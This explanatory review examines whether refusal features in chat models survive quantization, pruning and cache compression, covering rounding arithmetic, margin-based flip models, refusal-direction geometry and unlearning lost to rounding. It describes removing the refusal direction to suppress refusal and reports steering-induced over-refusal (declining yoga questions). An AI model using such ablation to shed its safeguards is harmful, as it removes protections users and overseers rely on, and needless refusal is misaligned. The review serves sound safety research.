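# Protecting safety-critical internal features when language models are compressed

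## How models represent refusal and what compression does to them

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits each. Developers usually release a chat model at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the same model takes roughly a quarter of the memory, which makes it small enough to fit on a laptop, but every weight picks up a small rounding error. Chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, and refusal may not survive the rounding as well as grammar or general knowledge does. Kaya (2026) writes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that people usually check that the 4-bit copy is still capable but assume, without testing, that it still refuses harmful requests.

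Someone other than the developer often does the rounding. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe a supply chain in which the developer vouches for the full-precision weights and a third party publishes the compressed file that people run. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, examined 305 files in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found no record that anyone had tested whether they worked. Seven of them solved at most six of 164 standard programming tasks. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's survey of Ollama machines left open to the internet, found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats observed and 16-bit formats 19%. One 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, appeared on 48% of the machines. Companies also compress models on their own servers, where NVIDIA's Blackwell chips handle 4-bit formats directly (*Inference Economics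 of Enterprise Coding Agents*, 2026).

When someone does test a build (one particular compressed copy, made by one method with one setting), they usually measure perplexity or benchmark accuracy. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to Q4_K_M. The file shrank by 69%, perplexity rose from 7.32 to 7.56, and the average over five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15. Most people would ship that build. Perplexity is good at detecting severe damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), for example, reports an unusable build with about 2,400 times the perplexity of its original. But perplexity is an average over many words of ordinary text, hardly any of which involve a decision about whether to refuse. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety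 Proxy Under Quantization*, treats relying on such figures as a shortcut, in which people measure quality first and test safety directly later, if at all.

An average score can also stay almost the same while many individual decisions change. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a decision model from Cloudflare, and its Q4_K_M build on 31,275 questions. The score changed by a net six questions, but 436 decisions got worse, so about 430 must have got better. A decision that differs between the original and the build is a flip, and the share of decisions that flip in either direction is churn, here just under 3%. Similarly, a build might refuse exactly as often as its original but comply with harmful requests that the original refused and refuse harmless ones that the original answered, which is over-refusal.

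Are the internal features behind refusal more fragile than others when compression reduces a model's capacity? Can compression protect them first, even if less important features degrade more?

### Activations, layers and feature directions

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called activations, a few thousand long in a mid-sized model. Each position in the list is called a channel. Unlike the model's weights, activations depend on the prompt.

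The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (an MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither part overwrites the list. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the two steps of a layer in a form that comes down to this:

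x̃ = x + Attn(x)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Here x is the list that enters the layer, and x′ is the list that leaves it. The running total is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

Concepts and behaviours seem to correspond to directions in this space more often than to single channels. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) likens these directions to sliders, each for a property that can be present to varying degrees. A slider's reading is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. If a model had only two channels, with activations 3 and 4, the reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the reading along (0.8, −0.6) would be 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. The same two channels would carry two features, one strongly present and one absent. If rounding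 turned the 3 into 3.5, the readings would become 5.3 and 0.4, so an error in one channel would disturb both features. Real models probably hold many more features than they have channels, with directions that overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.

Refusal appears to depend on a few feature directions. The best known is the refusal direction, which researchers find by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They can remove this direction to suppress refusal or add it to induce refusal.

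### The arithmetic of rounding

A code of b bits can name 2^b values, so 4 bits give sixteen. The simplest quantizer finds the smallest and largest weight in a group, lays evenly spaced values between them, and moves every weight to the nearest one. If the weights span a range R, the gap between neighbouring values, the step size, is

step = R / (2^b − 1)

A weight then lies at most half a step from its stored value. If all errors within that range are equally likely, the mean squared error is step²/12. One extra bit roughly halves the step and so, as Kurt notes, cuts the squared error to about a quarter.

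The step depends on the range R as well as the bit count, and R depends on which weights share a scale. For example, if four made-up weights of −0.20, −0.06, 0.25 and 2.80 share one scale at 4 bits, the range is 3.00 and the step is 3.00/15 = 0.20. If the largest weight has its own scale, the other three span 0.45 and their step falls to 0.03.

| Original weight | Stored with one shared scale | Error | Stored with separate scales | Error |
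|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.06 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2.80 | 2.80 | 0 | 2.80 | 0 |

Under the shared scale the second weight vanishes: its error is as large as the weight itself. The outlier that caused the trouble comes through untouched. Total squared error is 0.0061 in one case and 0.0001 in the other, a factor of 61. (The formula predicts a factor of about 44, but it describes an average over many weights, and four are too few to match it.)

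Practical quantizers therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale. The scales also take up storage, so Kaya's 4-bit builds use 4.5 bits per weight with blocks of 64 weights and 5 bits with blocks of 32.

A badly placed grid wastes range in much the same way. Many quantizers centre their grid on zero even when the weights are not centred there. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) gives the example of weights between −0.8 and 1.2. A zero-centred grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, which is 20% wider than necessary. This raises the squared error by 44%, because squared error grows with the square of the grid's width.

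Rounding errors in the weights cause errors in the activations. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Rounding replaces W with a nearby matrix Ŵ, which shifts the output by (Ŵ − W)x. Any component of that shift along the refusal direction strengthens or weakens the model's refusal signal.

### What people compress, and with which tools

Weight-only quantization leaves the activations at 16 bits. It suits chat on a laptop because a machine generating text for one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, as *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows. Activation quantization also rounds the activations, commonly with both weights and activations at 8 bits. Its main difficulty is the outlier channel, an activation coordinate whose values range far more widely than most, which increases any step size it shares with other channels. The large weight in the table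 above had the same effect.

A third target is the attention cache. To attend to earlier tokens, a model stores a key vector and a value vector for each of them at every layer, and in a long conversation these vectors dominate memory use. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) describes rounding them with one scale per layer, per token, per channel, or per group of channels (often 64). Using one scale for a whole layer is the most vulnerable to outliers. If one channel ranges over 30 units, the step at 4 bits is 2, and a channel whose values stay between −1 and 1 loses almost all its detail. According to the paper, designers of cache compression test it almost exclusively on perplexity, task accuracy and speed.

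Pruning sets some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Wanda, a pruning method that Chhabra and Khalili study, scores each weight by its size times the size of the activations it multiplies, then sets the weights with low scores to zero. Pruning and the various forms of quantization are all representational bottlenecks because each limits how much information a model's weights or activations can hold.

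Four names come up often in weight quantization. Round-to-nearest, the procedure in the worked example, needs no data beyond the weights. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to keep the layer's output on sample text as close as possible to the original. AWQ scales up the weights that are multiplied by large activations before rounding them, and divides those activations by the same factor to compensate. Doubling a weight in this way roughly halves its relative error. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, the engine inside Ollama. Its popular "K" builds, such as Q4_K_M, group weights into blocks within larger blocks, with separate scales at each level. They can also use mixed precision, which gives some parts of the model more bits than others.

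GPTQ and AWQ both depend on a sample of calibration text, and GGUF builds can optionally use one too, through an "importance matrix" of activation statistics. Patodiya rebuilt a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with and without such a matrix, holding the source weights and the mix of formats fixed. At three low-bit settings, the model solved none of 164 tasks without the matrix and between 76 and 113 with it, so bit count alone is a poor guide to what a build can do. The quantizer uses calibration text to estimate which errors matter most. If that text contains no harmful requests, nothing in the procedure favours the weights that refusal needs.

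### Few dimensions, small margins, few weights

The suspicion that refusal is fragile can rest on any of three claims, and discussions of compression often slide from one to another.

One claim is that refusal occupies few dimensions of a model's activations. This does not by itself imply that compression does extra damage to refusal. If rounding error has no preferred direction, then in a model with 4,096 channels any single direction receives on average 1/4,096 of the squared error. But a small share of the error could still do most of the harm. *Q-WAM* (2026) reports an example in a model that outputs actions rather than chat. A small subspace received 3.1% of the squared rounding error, exactly the share expected by chance, yet that error accounted for 97% of the estimated damage to the actions. A random subspace of the same size accounted for 2.9%.

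A second claim is that refusal has a small margin, meaning that a small change could reverse the decision to refuse. The margin varies between requests, so the same model may refuse a blatant request by a wide margin and an ambiguous one by a narrow margin. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) analyzes this effect in reward models, which score candidate replies, so the margin is the gap between two scores. If rounding adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance of a flip is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 31% when the margin is half of σ, 2.3% at twice σ and about 0.1% at three times σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred in decisions with margins under 2σ. Small margins can lead to flips whether or not the decision depends on few dimensions.

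Even if refusal is represented by a single feature direction, it need not be stored in a few weights. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so weights throughout the model may each contribute a little to one direction, and one weight may contribute to many directions. A model's general ability, however, does seem to depend heavily on a small share of its weights. When Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits, chosen by the size of their input activations, brought it back down to 11.39, while keeping a random 1% did not help.

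The claims also suggest different remedies. If refusal depends on a few weights, the obvious remedy is to store those weights with more bits. If the margin is small, strengthening the refusal signal would mean that the same noise changes fewer decisions. If refusal depends on a few directions, a quantizer could try to keep its errors out of them, much as unequal error protection in coding theory makes errors rarer in important information than in the rest. Xu and colleagues use both few dimensions and narrow margins to explain why models lose refusals when their caches are compressed, but a count of lost refusals cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

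## What theory predicts about features with few dimensions

In the simplest model of rounding error, having few dimensions does not make a feature fragile. Fragility depends on how strong the feature's signal is compared with the rounding error that affects it, and a one-dimensional feature can have a strong or weak signal.

### Signal and noise in a subspace

Xu and colleagues set up the problem as follows. A list of activations h has d channels. The safety features lie in a subspace of r dimensions, where r = 1 would mean a single refusal direction. Compression adds an error that averages zero and has the same variance σ² in every direction. The energy of h is its squared length, ‖h‖², and the part of h inside the subspace, h_S, has energy ‖h_S‖². Each dimension contributes σ² to the expected energy of the error, so the signal-to-noise ratios are

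whole space: SNR = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

subspace: SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²)

A small subspace collects less signal than the whole space, but it also collects less error. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives

SNR / SNR_S = (‖h‖²/d) / (‖h_S‖²/r) = 1/α

Here α is the subspace's energy per dimension divided by the average over all dimensions. The subspace is 1/α times as vulnerable as the whole space. If its dimensions carry average energy, α is 1 and the subspace is as vulnerable as the whole space, regardless of how many dimensions it has.

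For example, in a space of 4,096 channels with an average energy of 1 and an error variance of 0.01 per dimension, the overall signal-to-noise ratio is 100. A refusal direction with energy 1 has the same ratio. If its energy were 0.01, the ratio would be 1, and the error would be as large as the signal. If its energy were 40, the ratio would be 4,000.

Xu and colleagues note in their proof that low dimension alone adds no vulnerability. However, they describe safety features in their abstract as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full space. They get this figure by assuming that α is between 0.001 and 0.01, a range they chose because it would explain why some models lose many refusals while their perplexity barely changes. They also treat perplexity as a measure of the whole space's signal-to-noise ratio, although predicting the next word depends on particular directions too.

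The closest available measurements suggest a larger α. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, accounts for 1.01% of activation variance on one task and 0.67% on another. An average direction accounts for 1/d, so even 0.67% is above average in any model with more than 150 channels, and chat models have thousands. At 4,096 channels, 0.67% would make α about 27, though variance leaves out the mean activation and so is not quite the same as energy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is more closely related to refusal. It reports that 96% of the length of a refusal vector, found by subtracting averages, lay in the plane of the two directions along which activations vary most, which also suggests above-average energy. But the study compares refusals with wrong answers,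 so its "refusal" may mean declining a question rather than rejecting a harmful request.

Even an α well below 1 would not show that refusal is unusually fragile. That would require comparing refusal with other features, rather than with the average. In the truth-direction study, one other direction held about a third of all the variance. When a few directions hold that much, most of the rest have below-average variance, including many that the model needs for grammar and facts.

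Energy is also an imperfect measure of signal. Suppose the activation along the refusal direction is 10 on harmful requests and 9 on harmless ones. The energy is high, but only the gap of 1 distinguishes the two. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) measures this gap as the length of its refusal vector before rescaling, which is the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Comparing that gap with the error would be more informative about refusal than α is.

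### How margins turn noise into flips

Xu and colleagues also model the decision itself. The model refuses when

m = w·h − θ

is positive, where w holds the weight given to each channel, θ is a threshold and m is the margin. An error ε in the activations changes the margin by w·ε. If the error in each channel is normal and independent with variance σ², this change is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The flip formula for reward models then carries over, with σ‖w‖ in place of σ:

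chance of a flip = Φ(−m / (σ‖w‖))

The chance depends on m/‖w‖, the distance from the activations to the decision boundary, measured in units of noise. Doubling both w and θ doubles m and ‖w‖, so the chance stays the same. The formula does not include d or r.

Removing one bit roughly doubles the noise. The effect depends heavily on how wide the margin was:

| Margin in noise units | Chance of a flip | Chance after the noise doubles |
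|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% |

The chance that a refusal flips doubles for the narrowest margin and rises about fiftyfold for the widest. A model whose refusals all have similar margins could therefore look safe at one compression setting and lose many refusals at the next. In the proof, a refusal has less than a 5% chance of flipping when its margin exceeds 1.65 noise units, and more than a 25% chance when its margin is below 0.67. Moving a refusal from the first range to the second requires about 2.5 times as much noise, which comes from removing a little more than one bit of precision.

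If margins vary more, the decline should be more gradual. Xu and colleagues suggest that margins are similar when refusals depend on one critical layer and more varied when they draw on many. They offer this as a heuristic because it assumes the layers contribute independently.

When the noise is small, the requests near the boundary account for nearly all the flips. Averaging the formula over many requests then gives

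flip rate ≈ ρ₀ × σ‖w‖ / √(2π)

where ρ₀ is the density of margins close to zero. If 10% of requests fall within each unit of margin near zero, and the noise is half a unit, about 2% of decisions flip. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives an equivalent rule for a model's choice of next token: the density near zero times half the average size of the shift. The half is there because only shifts towards the boundary can cause a flip.

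That rule assumes that compression narrows margins as often as it widens them. Felicio checked this on 372 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies and found that, at fragile positions, a median of 50.4% of shifts narrowed the margin. The test texts were mostly mathematics, exam questions and Wikipedia articles, so the result may not hold for refusals.

There is some reason to think they do, at least under severe compression. Because m is positive, Φ(−m/(σ‖w‖)) is always below 50%, so noise without a preferred direction cannot flip more than half of a model's refusals. Yet Xu and colleagues saw one model lose 90.3% of them with a 4-bit cache. A single threshold with symmetric noise does not describe this result, so either the error pushed activations consistently towards compliance, or refusal involves several decisions in a row, each of which can fail.

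### When redundancy helps

If having few dimensions doesn't make a feature more fragile, spreading refusal over many dimensions might not make it more robust. That depends on whether the extra dimensions add signal.

Suppose a refusal signal has strength 2 in one direction and the noise has standard deviation 1. The margin is 2 standard deviations, and the chance that noise flips the signal is 2.3%. If the model instead has four copies of the signal, each with strength 2 and independent noise, their sum has strength 8. The noise in the sum has standard deviation √4 = 2, because independent errors partly cancel. The margin is now 4 standard deviations, and the chance of a flip is 0.003%. In general, k independent copies multiply the margin by √k.

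This model also uses four times as much energy for refusal. If the total energy stays fixed at 4, each of the four directions has an energy of 1 and therefore a strength of 1. Their sum has strength 4 and noise 2, so splitting the signal leaves the margin at the original 2 noise units. Geometrically, the four pieces form a single direction that runs diagonally across the four channels, and noise that is equal in every direction affects a diagonal the same way it affects an axis.

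Splitting the signal across channels does help when damage is local. Suppose compression also wipes out one of the four channels at random. If one channel carries the whole signal, the signal is lost a quarter of the time, and the decision then has a 50% chance of flipping. The average flip chance is about 14%. If the signal is split evenly, the three surviving pieces have a combined strength of 3 and noise of √3, a margin of 1.73 noise units. The flip chance is then 4.2% whichever channel is lost.

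Copies with correlated errors increase the margin by less than the √k rule implies. If the correlation between any two errors is c, averaging k copies leaves a variance of σ²(c + (1 − c)/k). With c = 0.25, the margin can at most double, however many copies there are. Errors are likely to be correlated when several later layers take the same damaged output from an earlier layer as input.

### Outlier channels and shared scales

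A shared quantization scale can create the local damage that makes spreading useful. Xu and colleagues prove a simple result about this. Let R_c be the range of channel c and R the largest range of any channel. With b bits and one shared scale, the step²/12 rule gives every channel a mean squared error of

R² / (12(2^b − 1)²)

With a separate scale for each channel, R_c replaces R. Averaging over the safety-critical channels and comparing the two errors gives the share of squared error that separate scales would remove:

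reduction = 1 − (mean of R_c² over safety channels) / R²

The number of bits cancels. Here are three made-up cases, each with three safety channels and a largest range of 30:

| Ranges of the safety channels | Mean squared range | Error removed by separate scales |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 6 | 16.3 | 98.2% |
| 2, 2, 30 | 302.7 | 66.4% |
| 27, 28, 30 | 804.3 | 10.6% |

In the middle row, one safety channel is the outlier, and separate scales still remove two thirds of the error. The benefit becomes small only when all the safety channels have ranges close to the largest. If each range is within 10% of the largest, separate scales remove at most 19% of the error.

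A small reduction means that the safety channels already have nearly the best resolution that 4 bits can give. In these examples, the shared step at 4 bits is 2, so a channel with a range of 27 covers more than 13 steps. The formula gives the reduction in error from using finer scales, but not the amount of error that refusal can tolerate.

It also relies on an approximation that fails in the worst cases. Suppose a channel's values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the step is 2 and zero is one of the stored values. Every value then rounds to zero, which erases all the information in the channel, but the mean squared error is only 0.083, a quarter of the 0.333 that the formula predicts.

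The refusal direction is a weighted mix of channels rather than a set of them. If errors in different channels are independent, the same derivation works once we weight each R_c² by the square of that channel's entry in the refusal direction. An outlier channel then affects refusal in proportion to its squared entry.

### Rare features in a crowded space

The calculations so far assume that no other feature's direction overlaps with those of refusal. Under superposition, feature directions do overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 100 other features are active with strength 1 and random signs, they add interference of √100/64, or about 0.16, to a refusal signal of strength 1, which uses up some of the margin before the model is compressed. Compression noise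 of 0.2 would raise the total disturbance to √(0.16² + 0.2²), or about 0.26.

Training determines which features overlap least with others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the networks represented all five in overlapping directions. Overlap causes little error if two features are seldom active together.

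Training on average loss gives less weight to rarer features. Suppose one feature matters in half of all texts and another in one text in a thousand, and that losing either raises the loss by the same amount on each text where it matters. Losing the common feature then raises the average loss 500 times as much. If harmful requests are rare in the training text and the model has few dimensions to spare, training does little to give the refusal feature a strong signal or a direction that overlaps little with other features.

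This argument is weaker for chat models because, after general training, developers train them specifically on harmful requests, which are common in that data and important to get right. Superposition is a reason to check whether refusal has a weak signal, but it does not predict that the signal is weak.

### Small updates lost to rounding

Safety training changes an existing model, often by a small amount per weight. If the changes are smaller than the quantizer's step, rounding might undo them. This mechanism does not depend on directions or margins.

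*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget particular material. In its example, the largest weight is 200 and the 4-bit step is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. The paper concludes that a 4-bit copy reflects only changes larger than 12.5. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) and *QUAIL* (2026) give similar explanations.

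For single weights, the threshold is wrong in both directions. A weight that goes from 12.4 to 12.6 changes by only 0.2, but its stored value jumps from 0 to 25. A weight that goes from −12 to 12 changes by 24, and its stored value stays at 0. What matters is whether the weight crosses a rounding boundary. If weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between boundaries, an update of size δ, smaller than the step Δ, carries a share δ/Δ of them across. Each of these moves by a full step, so the average change in the stored weights is

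(δ/Δ) × Δ = δ

The average change equals the intended update, but rounding adds noise with variance δ(Δ − δ) per weight. For an update δ of 0.001 and a step Δ of 0.02, rounding leaves 95% of the weights unchanged and moves the other 5% by 0.02, twenty times the intended amount. The standard deviation of the change is 0.0044, more than four times the update.

Whether this noise matters depends on how many weights share the update. If 10,000 weights contribute equally to one behaviour, their intended changes add up to 10 and the noise to only 0.44. If only ten weights contribute, the changes add up to 0.010 and the noise to 0.014. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, derive the same relationship, in which the signal-to-noise ratio grows roughly as √(nδ/Δ), where n is the number of weights. They compare the effect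 to dithering, in which engineers add noise before rounding to preserve averages.

By this reasoning, unlearning should mostly survive 4-bit rounding, but it did not in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They tested methods that make a model forget news articles or Harry Potter novels while preserving its other abilities. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After 4-bit rounding, they kept 83%. In one case, unlearning had lowered a model's score for reproducing the novels from 99.8 to 13.0, and 4-bit rounding raised it back to 75.6. Rounding to 8 bits hardly changed the scores. At 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ preserved the unlearning no better than simple rounding. A model trained without the news articles scored 20.8 before 4-bit rounding and 18.5 after it, so rounding did not create the knowledge.

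Yuan and Yuan traced much of this to how the training software stored weights. Their explanation depends on the assumption that weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between boundaries. The software kept weights in bf16, a 16-bit format whose stored values are further apart for larger numbers, and rounded after every training step. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any step smaller than about 0.00006. A typical unlearning step is around 0.00001, so even a hundred such steps left the weight unchanged. Near 0.002, the gap is only about 0.000015, so the same step is large enough to change the stored weight.

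In the two most widely used unlearning software packages, this froze between 83% and 95% of the weights. Nearly all the remaining changes were in weights smaller than about 0.004. Some 4-bit methods round a wide band of values around zero to zero or almost zero, so most of these changes make little or no difference to the compressed weights. Robot training has the same problem. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that bf16 storage erased between 96% and 99.95% of individual updates at a similar learning rate.

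To test the explanation, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding of stored weights during training. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average. It raised the share of weights that changed from 17% to 92%. After compression to FP4, a 4-bit format with a wide band around zero, the score for reproducing forgotten news articles fell from 30.2 to 0.09. That comparison flatters the fix, since the models had unlearned far past the target. So the two researchers also stopped training earlier, when all the models still reproduced some text:

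| How training stored the weights | Score before FP4 | Score after FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| bf16, ordinary rounding | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| bf16, stochastic rounding | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| 32-bit | 12.7 | 14.8 |

The 32-bit row helps rule out update size as the explanation. Stochastic rounding produced updates 79% larger than ordinary rounding did, and larger updates survive better anyway. With 32-bit storage, the updates were only 25% larger than with ordinary rounding, and the forgotten text still mostly stayed forgotten.

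In a further experiment, Yuan and Yuan trained a model with about a billion weights entirely in 32-bit arithmetic instead of bf16, and let unlearning change only 9.34% of the weights. When these were the weights nearest zero, quantizing to FP4 raised the measure of remembered material by 26.2 percentage points. When they were the largest weights or were chosen at random, the measure fell by about one point. Whether an update survives quantization can therefore depend on which weights it changes.

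In a larger model, confining the changes to small weights reproduced only part of the FP4 effect. The size of the updates mattered as well as their location. Very coarse simple rounding restored some forgotten text even after training with stochastic rounding. Rounding just once, at the end, can also damage a tiny update. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes how merging a very small fine-tuning update into a model's stored weights loses a large fraction of the update.

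Refusal could be at risk in the same way if a developer's safety training froze most of the weights. Yuan and Yuan trained a small Qwen2.5 model to give a standard refusal. When ordinary bf16 rounding had frozen its weights, they saw the same kind of loss under FP4 and pruning. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, as is standard in mixed-precision training, avoids the freezing. The risk therefore depends on how a particular model was trained, and users of a compressed copy rarely see the training records.

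Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, go further and treat compression as returning chat models to their behaviour before safety training. Their baseline results fit this only partly. On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3 before chat training and 62.6 after it. With weights and activations at 4 bits, four of the better quantizers gave scores between 51.6 and 57.5. Partial reversion could explain these scores, but so could ordinary noise. Simple rounding raised perplexity from 7 to 118 and gave a score of 37.5, well below the score of about 50 expected if the model had only lost its safety training.

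## How many dimensions refusal occupies

Refusal could be easier to protect if it occupies few dimensions, though having few dimensions does not make it fragile. If refusal depends on many directions that also serve general ability, there may be no separate set of directions to protect.

### Testing a single direction

The claim that refusal is one-dimensional comes mainly from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The researchers ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. For each model, they calculated a difference in means:

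r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and token position. Each layer and position gives a different r, so every model has many candidates. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests without changing much else.

They tested control in two ways. The removal test sets the reading along r to zero and leaves readings at right angles to r unchanged. In the earlier two-channel example, removing the first direction would change the readings from 5.3 and 0.4 to 0 and 0.4. If a model stops refusing harmful requests after the removal, its refusals depended on something along r.

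The addition test adds r to the activations on harmless requests. If the model starts refusing them, the direction is enough to trigger refusal. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

In each of the 13 models, a single direction passed both tests, and the paper calls it necessary and sufficient for refusal. But the researchers present the work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Neither test involved a compressed model.

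The removal and addition tests show whether a direction can control refusal, not whether it carries the whole refusal signal. Suppose a model refuses whenever two signals, a and b, which lie along perpendicular directions, add up to more than 4. A harmful request produces a = 3 and b = 2, so the model refuses. Removing a leaves 2 and removing b leaves 3, so either removal makes the model comply. On a harmless request, where both signals are near zero, adding 5 to either one triggers a refusal. Each direction therefore passes both tests while carrying only part of the signal.

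### Concept cones

Later work found more than one direction that passes. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of subtracting averages, favoring directions that controlled refusal and penalizing changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The optimized directions reduced this drop by 40% on average, which suggests that the difference in means captures more than refusal.

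They then searched for whole regions of directions, called concept cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

where b₁ to b_N are directions at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. However, when they sampled 256 directions from each cone, more of the samples worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was faster in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for such directions: the 14-billion-weight Qwen model has 5,120 channels and the 1.5-billion-weight model has 1,536.

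Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix signals. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, another at right angles to it weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, calling two directions "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Several directions met this standard and still controlled refusal, and removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms.

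That conclusion may be too strong. In the example with a and b, the two directions are independent, each controls refusal, and removing both does more than removing one. But there is only one decision, which depends on the sum a + b, a single direction running diagonally between the two. The margin formula would apply to that diagonal. A five-dimensional cone therefore doesn't show that refusal has five separate safeguards, all of which compression would have to break. The researchers also note that training all the directions to produce the same target responses may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

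In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which adding more stops improving control. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one direction controlled the refusal of harmful requests almost as well as two, three or five. Three methods of choosing that direction produced different directions that worked about equally well, as expected from the a + b example.

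By contrast, when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including questions about nuclear fusion, even five directions did not reliably control refusal. Some of this difference may come from how Wang and colleagues found the directions. For safety refusals, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, while for general refusals they compared refusing and helpful replies to the same question.

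### Signals that feed the decision

Even if one direction controls the final decision to refuse, other directions may contribute information to it. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction, and measured how the training shifted the model's activations.

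One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions at right angles to it responded to features of the prompt, including hypothetical framing and role-play. The number of directions needed to describe the shift varied by layer. With ordinary supervised training, the number was one in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With training on preferences between pairs of replies, the number was still rising at the last layer. Pan and colleagues suspect that a direction found by comparing two sets of prompts blends several of these signals.

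Removing one of the smaller directions made the model stop refusing one type of disguised request, but it still refused the others. Removing the dominant direction eliminated refusal altogether. A disguised request can therefore get through if the model fails to recognize the disguise or if the dominant signal is too weak.

A chain of steps could also explain why the model lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache. If refusal requires two independent steps and noise makes each succeed only half the time, the model loses 75% of its refusals. With four steps, it loses about 94%. Pan and colleagues show that refusal can depend on more than one step, but they did not study compression, and nobody has shown that a chain of steps explains the cache result.

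### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot do, and over-refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, cosine similarities between the category directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

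Despite these differences, adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused between 92% and 100% of the prompts it should refuse, and between 93% and 100% of the harmless ones. The style of refusal varied, however. Some directions led the model to stress that it was not human, while others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

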